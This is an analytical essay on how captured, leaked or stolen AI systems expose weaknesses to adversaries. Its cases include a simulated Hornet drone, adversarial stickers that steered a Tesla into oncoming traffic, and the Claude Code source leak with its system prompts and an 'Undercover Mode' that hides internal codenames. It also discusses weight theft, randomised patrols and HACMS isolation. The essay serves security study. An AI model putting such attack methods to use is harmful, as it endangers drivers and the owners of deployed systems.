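On 6 December 2026 Dmitry Kuzyakin, general designer of the Russian drone centre TsKBR, told the state news agency TASS that his engineers had broken into the "brain" of the Ukrainian Hornet drone. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026) reports the claim on the Russian state broadcaster's news site. Kuzyakin said the engineers had used neural-network hacking algorithms and a flight simulator to put the drone into a "cybernetic sleep", in which it flew missions and found and destroyed imaginary targets until they fully understood how it worked.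 He said they had also gained access to protocols and data libraries used by the Ukrainian army.

If the account is accurate, the main method was to watch a working copy. In the notation (*a*, *m′*) = π(*o*, *m*), the engineers had the Hornet's policy π on its original computer and replaced the surroundings with a simulator. Such a simulator repeats three steps:

1. It calculates what the camera and other sensors would detect at the drone's current position, and sends this to the drone's computer as the observation *o*.
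2. The drone's software responds with an action *a*, such as a turn.
3. The simulator works out where that action would take the drone, and returns to the first step.

The engineers don't have to read any of the code to run it in a simulator. Simulation has a big advantage over field observation when a weapon destroys itself at the end of its only mission. Someone on the ground sees a real Hornet only once, for the last few seconds of its flight. In a simulator, the engineers could have the same software attack a thousand virtual lorries in different weather, and could repeat any flight that surprised them.

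Kuzyakin's claim that the mechanism became fully clear is stronger than this method can support. Moore's proof implies that the Hornet could fly any number of simulated missions without revealing a trigger like the patrol robot's six lights. The simulator's images would also have to be realistic enough for the drone's neural network to respond as it does to real roads and vehicles.

The public evidence for the claim is thin and comes from one man, whose organisation develops drones and benefits from appearing capable. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) repeats the interview and adds that his engineers are interested in the American developers' mistakes as well as their achievements. Neither article includes code, footage of the simulation or a test result that others could check, and neither has a response from Ukraine or the manufacturer. Ukraine and the manufacturer would have good reason to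 say nothing even if the claim were false, so their silence isn't much evidence either way.

Earlier reports neither rule out the claim nor confirm it. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* says the Russians have collected and examined the remains of many Hornets. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press's *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russia had taken one apart but lacked the software that makes it work. Russian engineers could have recovered the software from another unit since then.

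Kuzyakin described the Hornet's behaviour in October, nearly six weeks before he announced the break-in. According to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he said that the drone has its starting point, direction and flight distance, but not its coordinates. When it reaches the right road, it turns to follow it, switches on its recognition system and searches for the types of object listed in its database.

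This is at least a plausible way to build such a drone. Errors grow when a system navigates by direction and distance alone. If the direction is wrong by one degree, then after 100 kilometres the drone is off course by

100 km × tan 1° ≈ 1.7 km

That is enough to miss a building by a wide margin, but a drone aiming for a long road across its path will still reach the road, at a different point.

It's hard to tell how much of this description required a captured drone. The pattern of strikes alone would show that Hornets hunt along roads, and Euromaidan Press names two of the highways. The December articles contain no new specific prediction about what a Hornet will do, so an outsider can't judge how much the engineers learned from the simulated flights.

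A working copy could help settle at least one dispute. The Russian outlet Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026) reports the claim that the Hornet confuses lorries with buses. The claim is politically charged because Russia accuses Ukraine of using the drone against civilian transport. Nobody can tell from a burnt-out bus whether the software mistook it for a lorry, whether buses were on the list of targets, or whether a human chose it. Someone with the software could test how it labels pictures of buses.

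### Tesla's Autopilot

The best-documented of the four cases involved no enemy. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes what Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, learned by taking control of the driver-assistance computer in a Tesla Model S. The researchers had root access, which let them read and change anything on the computer. Its software was unencrypted, but they had only the compiled version and had to work out what each part did.

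The researchers traced how camera images pass through the system. One large neural network handles most of the tasks, including finding lane markings. A separate network looks for rain on the windscreen and produces a score between 0 and 1 that helps determine whether the wipers start. The code also listed a camera called "selfie", which a passenger would never have noticed because the Model S didn't have one.

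Even with root access, the researchers could not fully read the networks, because Tesla had converted the calculations to a compact number format and compiled some layers in a private form. They therefore treated the rain network as a black box. But they could feed it any image and read the exact score, whereas an ordinary driver sees only whether the wipers move.

Even this was slow, because each test on the car's computer took at least a second. Testing the 1,228,800 pixels of one camera image separately would take about 14 days, and the results would apply only to that image. The researchers instead used a search method that improves a group of 50 candidate images together. It raised the rain score of one dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, well above their success threshold of about 0.25, while hardly changing how the image looked. When they fed the altered image to the computer, the wipers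 started running very fast.

An attacker outside the car can't set individual pixels in its camera image, so the researchers displayed patterns on a television in front of the car and used the car itself to find one that also started the wipers.

The team then tried to make the car miss a lane marking. They succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and concluded that the lane recognition was robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many worn and partly hidden lines, so they tried instead to make the car detect a false lane. The car treated a few small stickers at a junction as a continuation of its lane and, with automatic steering on, followed them into the oncoming lane.

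These two results probably have the same cause. If the patrol robot accepted a wider range of colours as amber, it would miss fewer real amber lights but would also accept more imitations. Similarly, a lane detector that recognises badly worn lines has to respond to very little paint.

The team also steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tencent Keen Security Lab's summary of the work includes Tesla's replies to all three findings.

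| Finding | Access needed to the target car | Tesla's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wipers start in dry weather | None | A television directly in front of the windscreen is not a real-world situation |
| Car steers into the oncoming lane | None | The driver can take over at any time and should be ready to |
| Researchers steer the car by gamepad | Control of its driver-assistance computer | Updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main vulnerability |

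Tesla's reply about the television is reasonable for the wipers. Its reply about the stickers is weaker because it depends on the driver reacting in time. It also doesn't address whether the software would behave differently next time.

The findings about the wipers and the lane matter most for prediction. The researchers used their access to one car to find inputs that should affect other cars running the same software, without breaking into them. This is the main step in the argument that one captured unit exposes a fleet. But they don't report how often the stickers worked or whether they tried them on a second car, so their work shows that the weakness existed but gives no failure rate.

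Someone without root access might also have discovered the effect of the stickers. Any owner could put markings on a private road and watch how the car responds, and the lab itself used the car's display to check which lanes it had recognised. Access to the software let the team test images before going outdoors. It also let them trace the error to the decision to base steering only on the lanes the cameras recognised. They suggested that the car should ignore a lane if it can tell that the lane leads into oncoming traffic.

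### The source code of Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. On 31 March 2026, security researcher Chaofan Shou found its full source code in npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. Version 2.1.88 of the package mistakenly included a source map, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Companies usually publish such programs in a compressed, hard-to-read form, and a source map links that form back to the original code.

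The Hacker News (2026) reports that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging the release, and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The company withdrew the package, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, programmers had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. BeyondMachines reports that a version released in February 2025 had a similar problem.

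These facts are much better established than those about the Hornet, because the owner confirmed the leak and thousands of strangers could examine the files. The leak added less than its size suggests, because every user already had the program in compressed form and could run it. Outsiders gained a version with the engineers' names and structure, which makes the same program far easier to understand.

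They didn't gain the weights of the Claude models, which stay on Anthropic's servers. An agent like this has three parts, which work in sequence:

*a* = *A*(*W*(*P*(*o*, *m*)))

*P* is the code that assembles a prompt from the user's request, the relevant files and the memory of earlier steps. *W* is the model, which turns the prompt into a reply. *A* is the code that turns the reply into an action, such as editing a file. The leak revealed *P* and *A* but not *W*.

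Similarly, someone with the patrol robot's ordinary code but not its weights might read the light sequence without knowing exactly which lamps count as amber.

The surrounding code can support some firm predictions about an agent even if nobody can predict the model. If *A* always asks the user for permission before deleting a file, it will ask no matter what the model writes, provided there is no other way to delete files. A reader can check this without the weights. But an agent that can run arbitrary commands has many other ways to delete a file, so the code only loosely limits what it might do.

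An outsider who reads *P* also learns what instructions the model receives. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) reports that the leak included system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions the code that connects the agent to its tools. Someone who knows the instructions can better guess how the agent will respond, but the model may interpret them unexpectedly or fail to follow them.

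One discovery resembles the robot's hidden exception. BeyondMachines describes an "Undercover Mode" designed to stop the agent from revealing internal codenames when Anthropic's employees use it on open-source projects. An outsider could have used Claude Code for years without encountering this mode, since it is meant for employees. Someone who watched an employee use it would see only that no codenames appeared, but a reader of the source could find the mode by searching for the right word.

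The leak also exposed switches for unreleased features. These show what Anthropic's engineers had worked on, but they are weak evidence of what the product will do later, because companies abandon many half-built features.

An adversary doesn't need the weights to test the complete agent. Anyone with an account can run Claude Code with the real model, and the leaked source helps them choose what to test. They can't test it privately, because every prompt passes through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic can also change the model without changing the code that leaked, which would make earlier forecasts of the agent's judgement out of date.

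### Theft of the weights

A thief who also took the weights could run the model in private and keep using that version indefinitely. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a company's model weights. It also describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The study assesses what attackers could do rather than how many thefts have occurred, which would be hard to count because some probably go unnoticed.

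Model weights have leaked without any break-in. In early 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Anyone who downloaded them could run the models on any input and retrain them, and Meta had no practical way to recall the copies.

Stolen weights would not be enough to predict a product such as Claude Code, because the same model behaves differently with other instructions and tools. A thief who also had the leaked source could predict it much more accurately. They could run the agent privately on thousands of invented projects and look for one in which it did something harmful. The results would apply to other people's copies only if those copies used the same model and a similar version of the program, and Anthropic's servers added no further checks.

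## Keeping a system secure when its code is known

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a system to encipher military telegraph messages. In Petitcolas's English version (*Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023), one requirement is that an enemy can steal the system "without causing trouble", and another is that its users can easily remember and change the keys, which are short secret values. Cryptographers now state Kerckhoffs's principle as the rule that a system's security should depend only on its key, and that designers should treat everything else as public.

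Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), likewise assumed that "the enemy knows the system". Codebreakers often don't, but Shannon argued that they can then treat the choice of system as part of the key. If a thief can't tell which of 1,000 designs a robot uses, this multiplies the thief's search by 1,000, but adding ten binary digits to the key would multiply it by 1,024 with almost no extra effort. Shannon also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because designers have to expect that somebody will eventually find out how their system works.

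### A patrol robot with a key

The patrol robot's six lights are a poor key because a thief with a working copy can find them in 100 seconds, and anyone who films a maintenance crew using them can repeat them the next night.

Suppose the designers replace the lights with a 128-bit key *K*, a string of 128 random binary digits stored in both the robot and the crew's handset. A visit then goes like this:

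1. The handset asks the robot to stand down.
2. The robot generates a random number *r*, long enough that it will almost certainly never come up again, and sends it to the handset.
3. The handset calculates a tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *r*) and sends it back.
4. The robot does the same calculation and stands down only if the two tags match.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a public function that turns a key and a message into a short string called a tag. If the MAC is secure, nobody without the key has a practical way to calculate the tag for a new message, even after seeing the tags for many other messages.

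A thief who has all of the robot's code except *K* knows exactly how it decides to stand down, but still has to find the right key among 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possibilities. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. The six lights were equivalent to only a 20-bit key.

A fixed sequence of 39 lights would be just as hard to guess as *K*, but anyone who saw it once could replay it. The robot prevents this by sending a different random number *r* each time. A tag recorded last night is valid only for last night's number, so it won't work tonight.

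Unlimited private experiments don't help the thief either. The thief can put their own key into the stolen software and watch it stand down on command, but this reveals nothing about *K*. The design also doesn't depend on obfuscating the program, so the theorem that no obfuscator works for every program doesn't affect it.

### When the thief has the key too

The robot needs *K* to check the tags, so *K* has to be stored inside it. A thief who reads *K* from the robot's memory can calculate the right tag for any number. If all 100 robots share one key, the thief can make them all stand down at once, as with the lights.

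The simplest improvement is to give each robot its own key. A stolen key then works only on the robot it came from. The handset has to store 100 keys, or calculate each one from a master key, which makes the handset more valuable to steal.

Digital signatures give stronger protection because the handset signs *r* and the robot holds only the public key, which can't produce signatures. A thief can take the robot apart completely without learning how to make another robot stand down. But robots usually need some secrets of their own, for example to prove to the control room that a video comes from them, so capturing a robot will rarely be harmless.

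In each version, the owner can recover from a theft by issuing new keys, without redesigning the robot, but only after learning of the theft.

### Why a learned policy has no single key

Changing the key protects only the command to stand down. A thief can still use the stolen weights to look for a coat that keeps the camera from recognising its wearer as a person.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They advise researchers who propose a defence against adversarial inputs to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it meets two conditions:

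- The defender can easily replace it after a leak.
- An attacker who queries the system can't extract any of it.

A cryptographic key is easy to replace and hard to work out from a system's behaviour, but a network's weights do badly on both counts. Replacing them means training the network again, and queries can reveal the weights of a small network exactly, or enough about a larger one to build a useful imitation. Retraining also may not remove the weakness, since the ring attack on KataGo kept succeeding after the program was retrained.

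Adding a secret to a network doesn't necessarily make it more secure. Carlini and colleagues consider a defence that adds the same secret numbers to every output. If an attacker knows that the undefended network would give "person" a score of 0.70, and sees the defended one give 0.75, they can work out that the secret number added to that score is 0.05.

Other defences hide the gradients that show an attacker which way to change an input. Attackers have got round these defences by estimating the gradients from queries, or by calculating them from a different measure of error. The harmful inputs still existed, and the defence had only made them harder to find by one method. Carlini and colleagues report that most proposed defences were quickly shown to be ineffective, and they see very little value in testing a defence only against attackers who haven't adapted to it.

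They do accept randomness as a secret if the system draws it afresh each time it runs. An attacker who knows the probabilities still can't know the next draw. This may not be enough to protect an image classifier, because the attacker can look for an input that fools it on most draws. Randomness is more useful when the system has to choose between several reasonable actions, such as which gate to guard.

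### Matching pennies

Shannon compared his assumption to one in game theory, that a player's opponent "finds out" the player's strategy. In matching pennies, the simplest example, two players each choose heads or tails in secret, then reveal their choices. The matcher wins a point from the evader if the coins match and loses one if they differ.

Suppose the evader plays heads with probability *p*, and the matcher knows *p*. The matcher's average gain per round is

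playing heads: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

playing tails: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

If *p* is 0.6, the matcher can play heads every time and win 0.2 points a round on average. If *p* is 0.5, both expressions are zero, so the matcher gains nothing by knowing the strategy. The evader could then publish the program that makes the choices and be no worse off.

Knowing the draws is completely different. A matcher who knows how the next coin will land wins a point every round, whatever *p* is.

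### Two gates with unequal stakes

Equal probabilities are best in matching pennies because heads and tails are worth the same. Suppose instead that a thief could steal $40,000 of equipment through the depot's north gate and $10,000 through its south gate. One robot can guard only one gate a night, and a thief who tries the guarded gate gets nothing.

If the robot guards the north gate with probability *p*, the expected loss is

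attack on the north gate: 40,000 × (1 − *p*)

attack on the south gate: 10,000 × *p*

An intruder who knows *p* will choose the gate with the larger expected loss. Raising *p* lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the owner does best where they are equal:

40,000 − 40,000*p* = 10,000*p*

*p* = 0.8

The expected loss is then $8,000 whichever gate the intruder tries.

| How the robot chooses | Best plan for an intruder who knows this | Expected loss |
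| --- | --- | --- |
| Always north | Enter by the south gate | $10,000 |
| North and south on alternate nights | Wait for a south night and enter by the north gate | $40,000 |
| Fair coin toss each night | Enter by the north gate | $20,000 |
| North with probability 0.8 | Either gate | $8,000 |

Choosing the gate by a fair coin toss does worse than always guarding the north gate, so randomness helps only if the probabilities are suitable. A fixed rota of four north nights and one south night has the same frequencies as the best strategy, but an intruder who knows the rota can wait for the fifth night and take $40,000.

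The owner can even benefit from the intruder knowing the probabilities. Suppose getting caught costs the intruder the equivalent of $40,000. Attacking the north gate then loses money on average if *p* is above 0.5, and attacking the south gate loses money on average if *p* is below 0.8. If *p* is between 0.5 and 0.8, an intruder who knows *p* and wants to make money will stay at home. One who wrongly believes that the robot never guards the south gate might still attack there.

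### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this approach in August 2007. They had too few officers to check cars on every road into the airport at all times. Pita, Jain and colleagues wrote a program called ARMOR to schedule the checkpoints, which they describe in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009). From November 2007, ARMOR also scheduled patrols with dogs in the terminals.

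ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. The police choose a probability for each possible set of checkpoints. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not which set will be used that day, and then picks a road or decides not to attack. The program allows for several types of attacker with different aims and resources.

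In an example with two checkpoints and three possible sites, A and B are valuable and C is not. ARMOR might choose A and B with probability 70 percent, A and C with 15 percent, and B and C with 15 percent. Sites A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85 percent of the time, and C 30 percent. For each schedule, the program draws a pair of sites at random with these probabilities and shows the police the result.

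Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with ones that gave every option the same probability. In their model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on an equal-probability schedule, scoring 1.37 against −1.47 on one Friday. But the scores come from the same estimates of damage and risk that ARMOR uses to choose its schedules, so the comparison can't show whether those estimates are right.

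The field evidence is weaker. The police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car, but nobody knows how many they would have made with another schedule. According to *Security Applications* (2009), such systems are hard to evaluate because security forces are reluctant to release data, weakening protection for an experiment could be unethical, and the number of planned attacks varies for unrelated reasons. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has nevertheless used a related program, based on the same research group's methods, to assign marshals to flights since 2009, according to CREATE's *Developing Algorithms and Software Assistants for Security Domains*.

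ARMOR certainly improved on the old system in one way. The police told Pita and colleagues that they had previously alternated checkpoints, which is the $40,000 mistake in the two-gate example.

Officers can override ARMOR when they have specific intelligence. If they forbid a checkpoint at site C, the program has to choose A and B every time, and an observer could soon predict the schedule. ARMOR therefore warns officers when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one, but leaves the decision to them.

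### What randomness costs the operator

A robot that guards the north gate with probability 0.8 each night will be there on about 80 of the next 100 nights, and almost certainly on between 70 and 90. The operator can't predict which gate it will guard tonight any better than the intruder can. Randomness is suitable only for choices where every possible outcome is safe. It may be acceptable for choosing a gate, but a maintenance crew needs to know where the robot will be, and a driver needs to know that a car will stop at a red light.

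By keeping a copy of the random seed, the operator can recover the exact forecast and calculate tonight's gate in advance. The seed must then be kept secret like any other key, because anyone who captures it can make the same calculation. A careful owner would load only one night's choices onto each robot, so that a thief can't learn the next night's choices from a stolen robot. The random-number generator must also be cryptographic, because an observer who sees enough output from some ordinary generators can calculate the rest.

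In patrol simulations by Ward and colleagues, an intruder who could foresee the robots' random choices did far better than one who learned by watching.

### The HACMS helicopter

Keys and random draws protect a system only if an attacker can't get round them through a programming error. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in about 2012, aimed to build vehicle software without such errors. Its main test vehicles were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

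DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack both aircraft. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team had the source code and documentation and attended design meetings. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the hackers broke into the original helicopter within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

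An attacker can get around encryption without guessing the key. In a demonstration described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, hackers broke into the video camera's software on an unprotected quadcopter, overwrote the keys that protected the radio link, and flew the aircraft to their own base. The encryption may have been sound, but the camera's software had access to the stored keys.

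HACMS engineers prevented this by dividing the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the separate flight computer, into isolated compartments. A small operating-system core called seL4 enforces the divisions. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers used formal proof to show that no component can alter data that the security policy puts off limits to it. The design works roughly like this:

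1. The radio component receives a message and passes it to a cryptographic component, the only one that holds the keys.
2. The cryptographic component checks that the message comes from an authorised ground station.
3. If it does, the command goes on to the flight computer. Otherwise the command goes no further.
4. The camera software runs in its own compartment. It can send data to the other components but can't read their memory or command the flight computer.

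The engineers didn't have to verify everything. For example, the network software was ordinary C code, but an attacker who took it over could only alter or inject encrypted messages, which the cryptographic component would reject.

DARPA's own case study, *HACMS*, says that the red team spent six weeks trying to break into the improved helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the hackers a foothold in the camera's compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* specifies that they had root access, meaning complete control of that compartment, and still couldn't get out of it. The engineers were confident enough to repeat the attack in flight with people on board. Cofer and colleagues report that a virus from a compromised USB device failed to spread through the mission computer, and that malicious camera software failed to change the helicopter's route.

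One team's six weeks of failed attacks are good evidence that a system can withstand attackers who know its code, but they don't prove that no attack exists. A mathematical proof also supports the isolation, but it doesn't cover leaks through the timing of operations, and the argument that connects the isolation to the security of the whole aircraft is informal.

The engineers also made assumptions that matter after a capture. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, and acknowledge that they have no simple remedy if an attacker takes over an authorised identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the quadcopter autopilot's guarantee about incoming commands covered only malformed messages. The properties Fisher lists include acting on every authenticated message the vehicle receives, so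 a vehicle with that property would also obey someone who had stolen a key.

The proofs also didn't cover how the camera software interprets an image. For a learned policy, they limit the damage it can do. The patrol robot's designers could put its neural network in an isolated compartment and have a small, verified program reject any route that leaves the depot. Someone with the weights might still make the robot miss an intruder, but couldn't use that mistake to send it out of the depot.

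### Making a captured unit less useful

Four common protections limit what a captor gains.

| Protection | What it can deny the captor | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption and erasure | The code, weights and keys | It may act too late, or by mistake |
| Frequent updates | Lasting use of what they find | Flaws can survive an update |
| Varied software | One attack that works on the whole fleet | There are more versions to test |
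| Remote computing | The weights and most of the code | Jamming and delay |

Encrypted storage protects a robot's software while the robot is switched off. A running robot has to decrypt its software, so the decryption key is in its memory. Designers can have the robot erase that key if somebody opens the case or carries the robot outside its permitted area. Erasing a 128-bit key takes almost no time, and the gigabytes of encrypted weights are useless without it. Ukrainian officials were able to examine the software of the Molniya drone that hit Zaporizhzhia because its module was unencrypted.

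If each of 100 robots erases its key by mistake on one night in 1,000, the owner will lose the use of a robot about once every ten nights. An opponent might also learn to trigger erasures by shaking the robots.

Updates work best for secrets that are easy to replace. If each key lasts one night, a stolen key is useless the next day. Updates to weights are slower and, as with KataGo, may leave a variant of the same flaw in place. Cofer and colleagues note that the software built into vehicles is often difficult to patch, partly because it has to be certified. The robot also has to check a signature on every update, or an attacker could use the update system to replace all the robot's software.

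Less obviously, varying the software across a fleet makes it more likely that at least some of the machines are vulnerable. Suppose each version has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw that a captor can exploit, independently of the others. With one version, the whole fleet has a 20 percent chance of being vulnerable. With four versions, that chance falls to 0.16 percent, but the chance that at least one version is vulnerable rises to 59 percent. An army that can tolerate losing a quarter of its drones but not all of them should therefore prefer four versions, while an owner whose robots each guard something irreplaceable should prefer one.

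Using several versions also weakens testing, because each version gets fewer trials. If four versions evenly share 1,000 patrols without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2 percent on each version's failure rate, compared with 0.3 percent if a single version ran every patrol. The versions may share weaknesses too, since the ring attack on KataGo also works on other Go programs.

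### On-board models and radio links

With remote computing, the robot sends its camera images to a server and receives instructions. The weights never leave the server, so a thief gets little more than the robot's hardware and an access key. The thief could query the server until the owner cancels the key, but the owner could see the queries.

But the robot becomes useless if an opponent blocks the link. Cofer and colleagues assume that attackers can always jam a radio, and require the aircraft to have a set behaviour for when the link fails. That behaviour has to be stored on board, where a captor can study it. An opponent with a jammer can then choose when to trigger it.

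*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines this choice for military drones. The most capable models need more memory and computing power than a small drone can carry, so a drone that uses them probably depends on an outside computer and a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models don't need the link but can do less. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two.

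Delay is a problem even when nobody interferes. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres while it waits half a second for an answer.

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. If so, the military can't rely on running its models remotely to keep them out of enemy hands. CSIS describes the Russian V2U drone as flying autonomously where signals are denied. To do this, the drone has to carry everything it needs on board, so anyone who recovers it intact can study what it carries.

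GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years, if current trends in efficiency and hardware continue. Each captured drone could then contain weights that are valuable for much more than predicting how drones behave. GovAI suggests that leading AI companies may refuse to let their models run in combat zones because the weights could be stolen.

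Models with openly published weights avoid this problem, because an enemy can download them anyway. The best of them come from China, which GovAI regards as a difficulty for the United States. Using an open model also lets an enemy practise on a model closely related to the drone's before capturing one, even if the owner keeps any further training secret.

### The dispute over secrecy

Designers who assume the enemy has the code can still keep it secret. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, quoted in an encyclopedia article also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reports that one part of the US National Security Agency assumed the first unit of any new device would go straight to the Kremlin. Bellovin still sees nothing wrong with trying to keep a design secret to give the enemy one more obstacle, provided that nobody relies on the secrecy.

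His example is the German Enigma cipher machine. British codebreakers were held up because they didn't know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors. Polish mathematicians had already guessed correctly that the keys were wired in alphabetical order, so the secret delayed them very little. The Germans had no way of knowing how much it had delayed either group.

DARPA says that obscurity and a lack of network connections once gave vehicle software and similar systems some protection. That protection weakened as manufacturers adopted widely used software and attackers got better tools for reverse-engineering programs.

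Secrecy protects learned systems more than it protects ciphers. A well-designed cipher is just as secure after its design leaks, but a neural network probably has weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and its owner can't remove them by changing a key. Keeping the weights secret forces an opponent to use slower methods. In the football experiments by Casper and colleagues, the black-box adversary needed about ten times as much practice as the white-box one. Such a delay helps much more when a system will be in use for six months than when it will be in use for twenty years.

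Supporters of openness argue that it lets friendly investigators find flaws before an enemy does. Because anyone can download KataGo, academics rather than cheats discovered the ring attack, and KataGo's developer began training it against the attack. But openness doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the flaws. Nearly half the defects that scans found in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, were still unresolved when the scans ended.

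Owners can get much of this benefit without publishing anything. In HACMS, all researchers had access to the quadcopter's software and Boeing's engineers were the only ones with access to the helicopter, but the red team saw everything about both. Los Angeles airport took a similar approach with ARMOR, whose schedules are meant to work against someone who knows the probabilities. Pita and colleagues still withheld the number of attacker types that the police had entered.

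The dispute is sharper when someone other than the owner has found the flaw. American police want ways to stop drones that fly where they shouldn't. Shooting at drones or jamming radio signals over a crowd is dangerous, and it is much safer to take control of a drone and land it. *Government Playing a Dangerous Game With Drone Cybersecurity* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cites a report that the FBI did this more than once near a World Cup stadium. Companies sell equipment for taking control of drones, but it stops working if manufacturers fix the weaknesses it depends on.

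Stanley argues that no vulnerability can be reserved for good purposes. If officials know how to hijack a drone and don't tell its manufacturer, every drone with the same software remains vulnerable to criminals too. As the ACLU's representative on a Federal Aviation Administration committee in 2023, he recommended requiring anyone who discovers such a flaw to report it to the manufacturer immediately. He also called for a ban on deliberate backdoors, though he thinks manufacturers are unlikely to be building them now.

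The harm from keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon someone else would find it. A subtle error might stay hidden for years, and police could meanwhile use it to land some dangerous drones safely. But according to Stanley, many consumer drones send data unencrypted and don't properly check who is giving the commands. Criminals can find weaknesses like these on their own, so his argument is convincing for such drones.

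Manufacturers could instead fix the flaws and give the authorities a key for taking control. This would look more like Kerckhoffs's principle, since the manufacturer could replace the key after a leak. But the key would have to work on every drone of that type, and police forces across the country would need a copy. A thief could then steal one of the police's takeover devices instead of capturing a drone.
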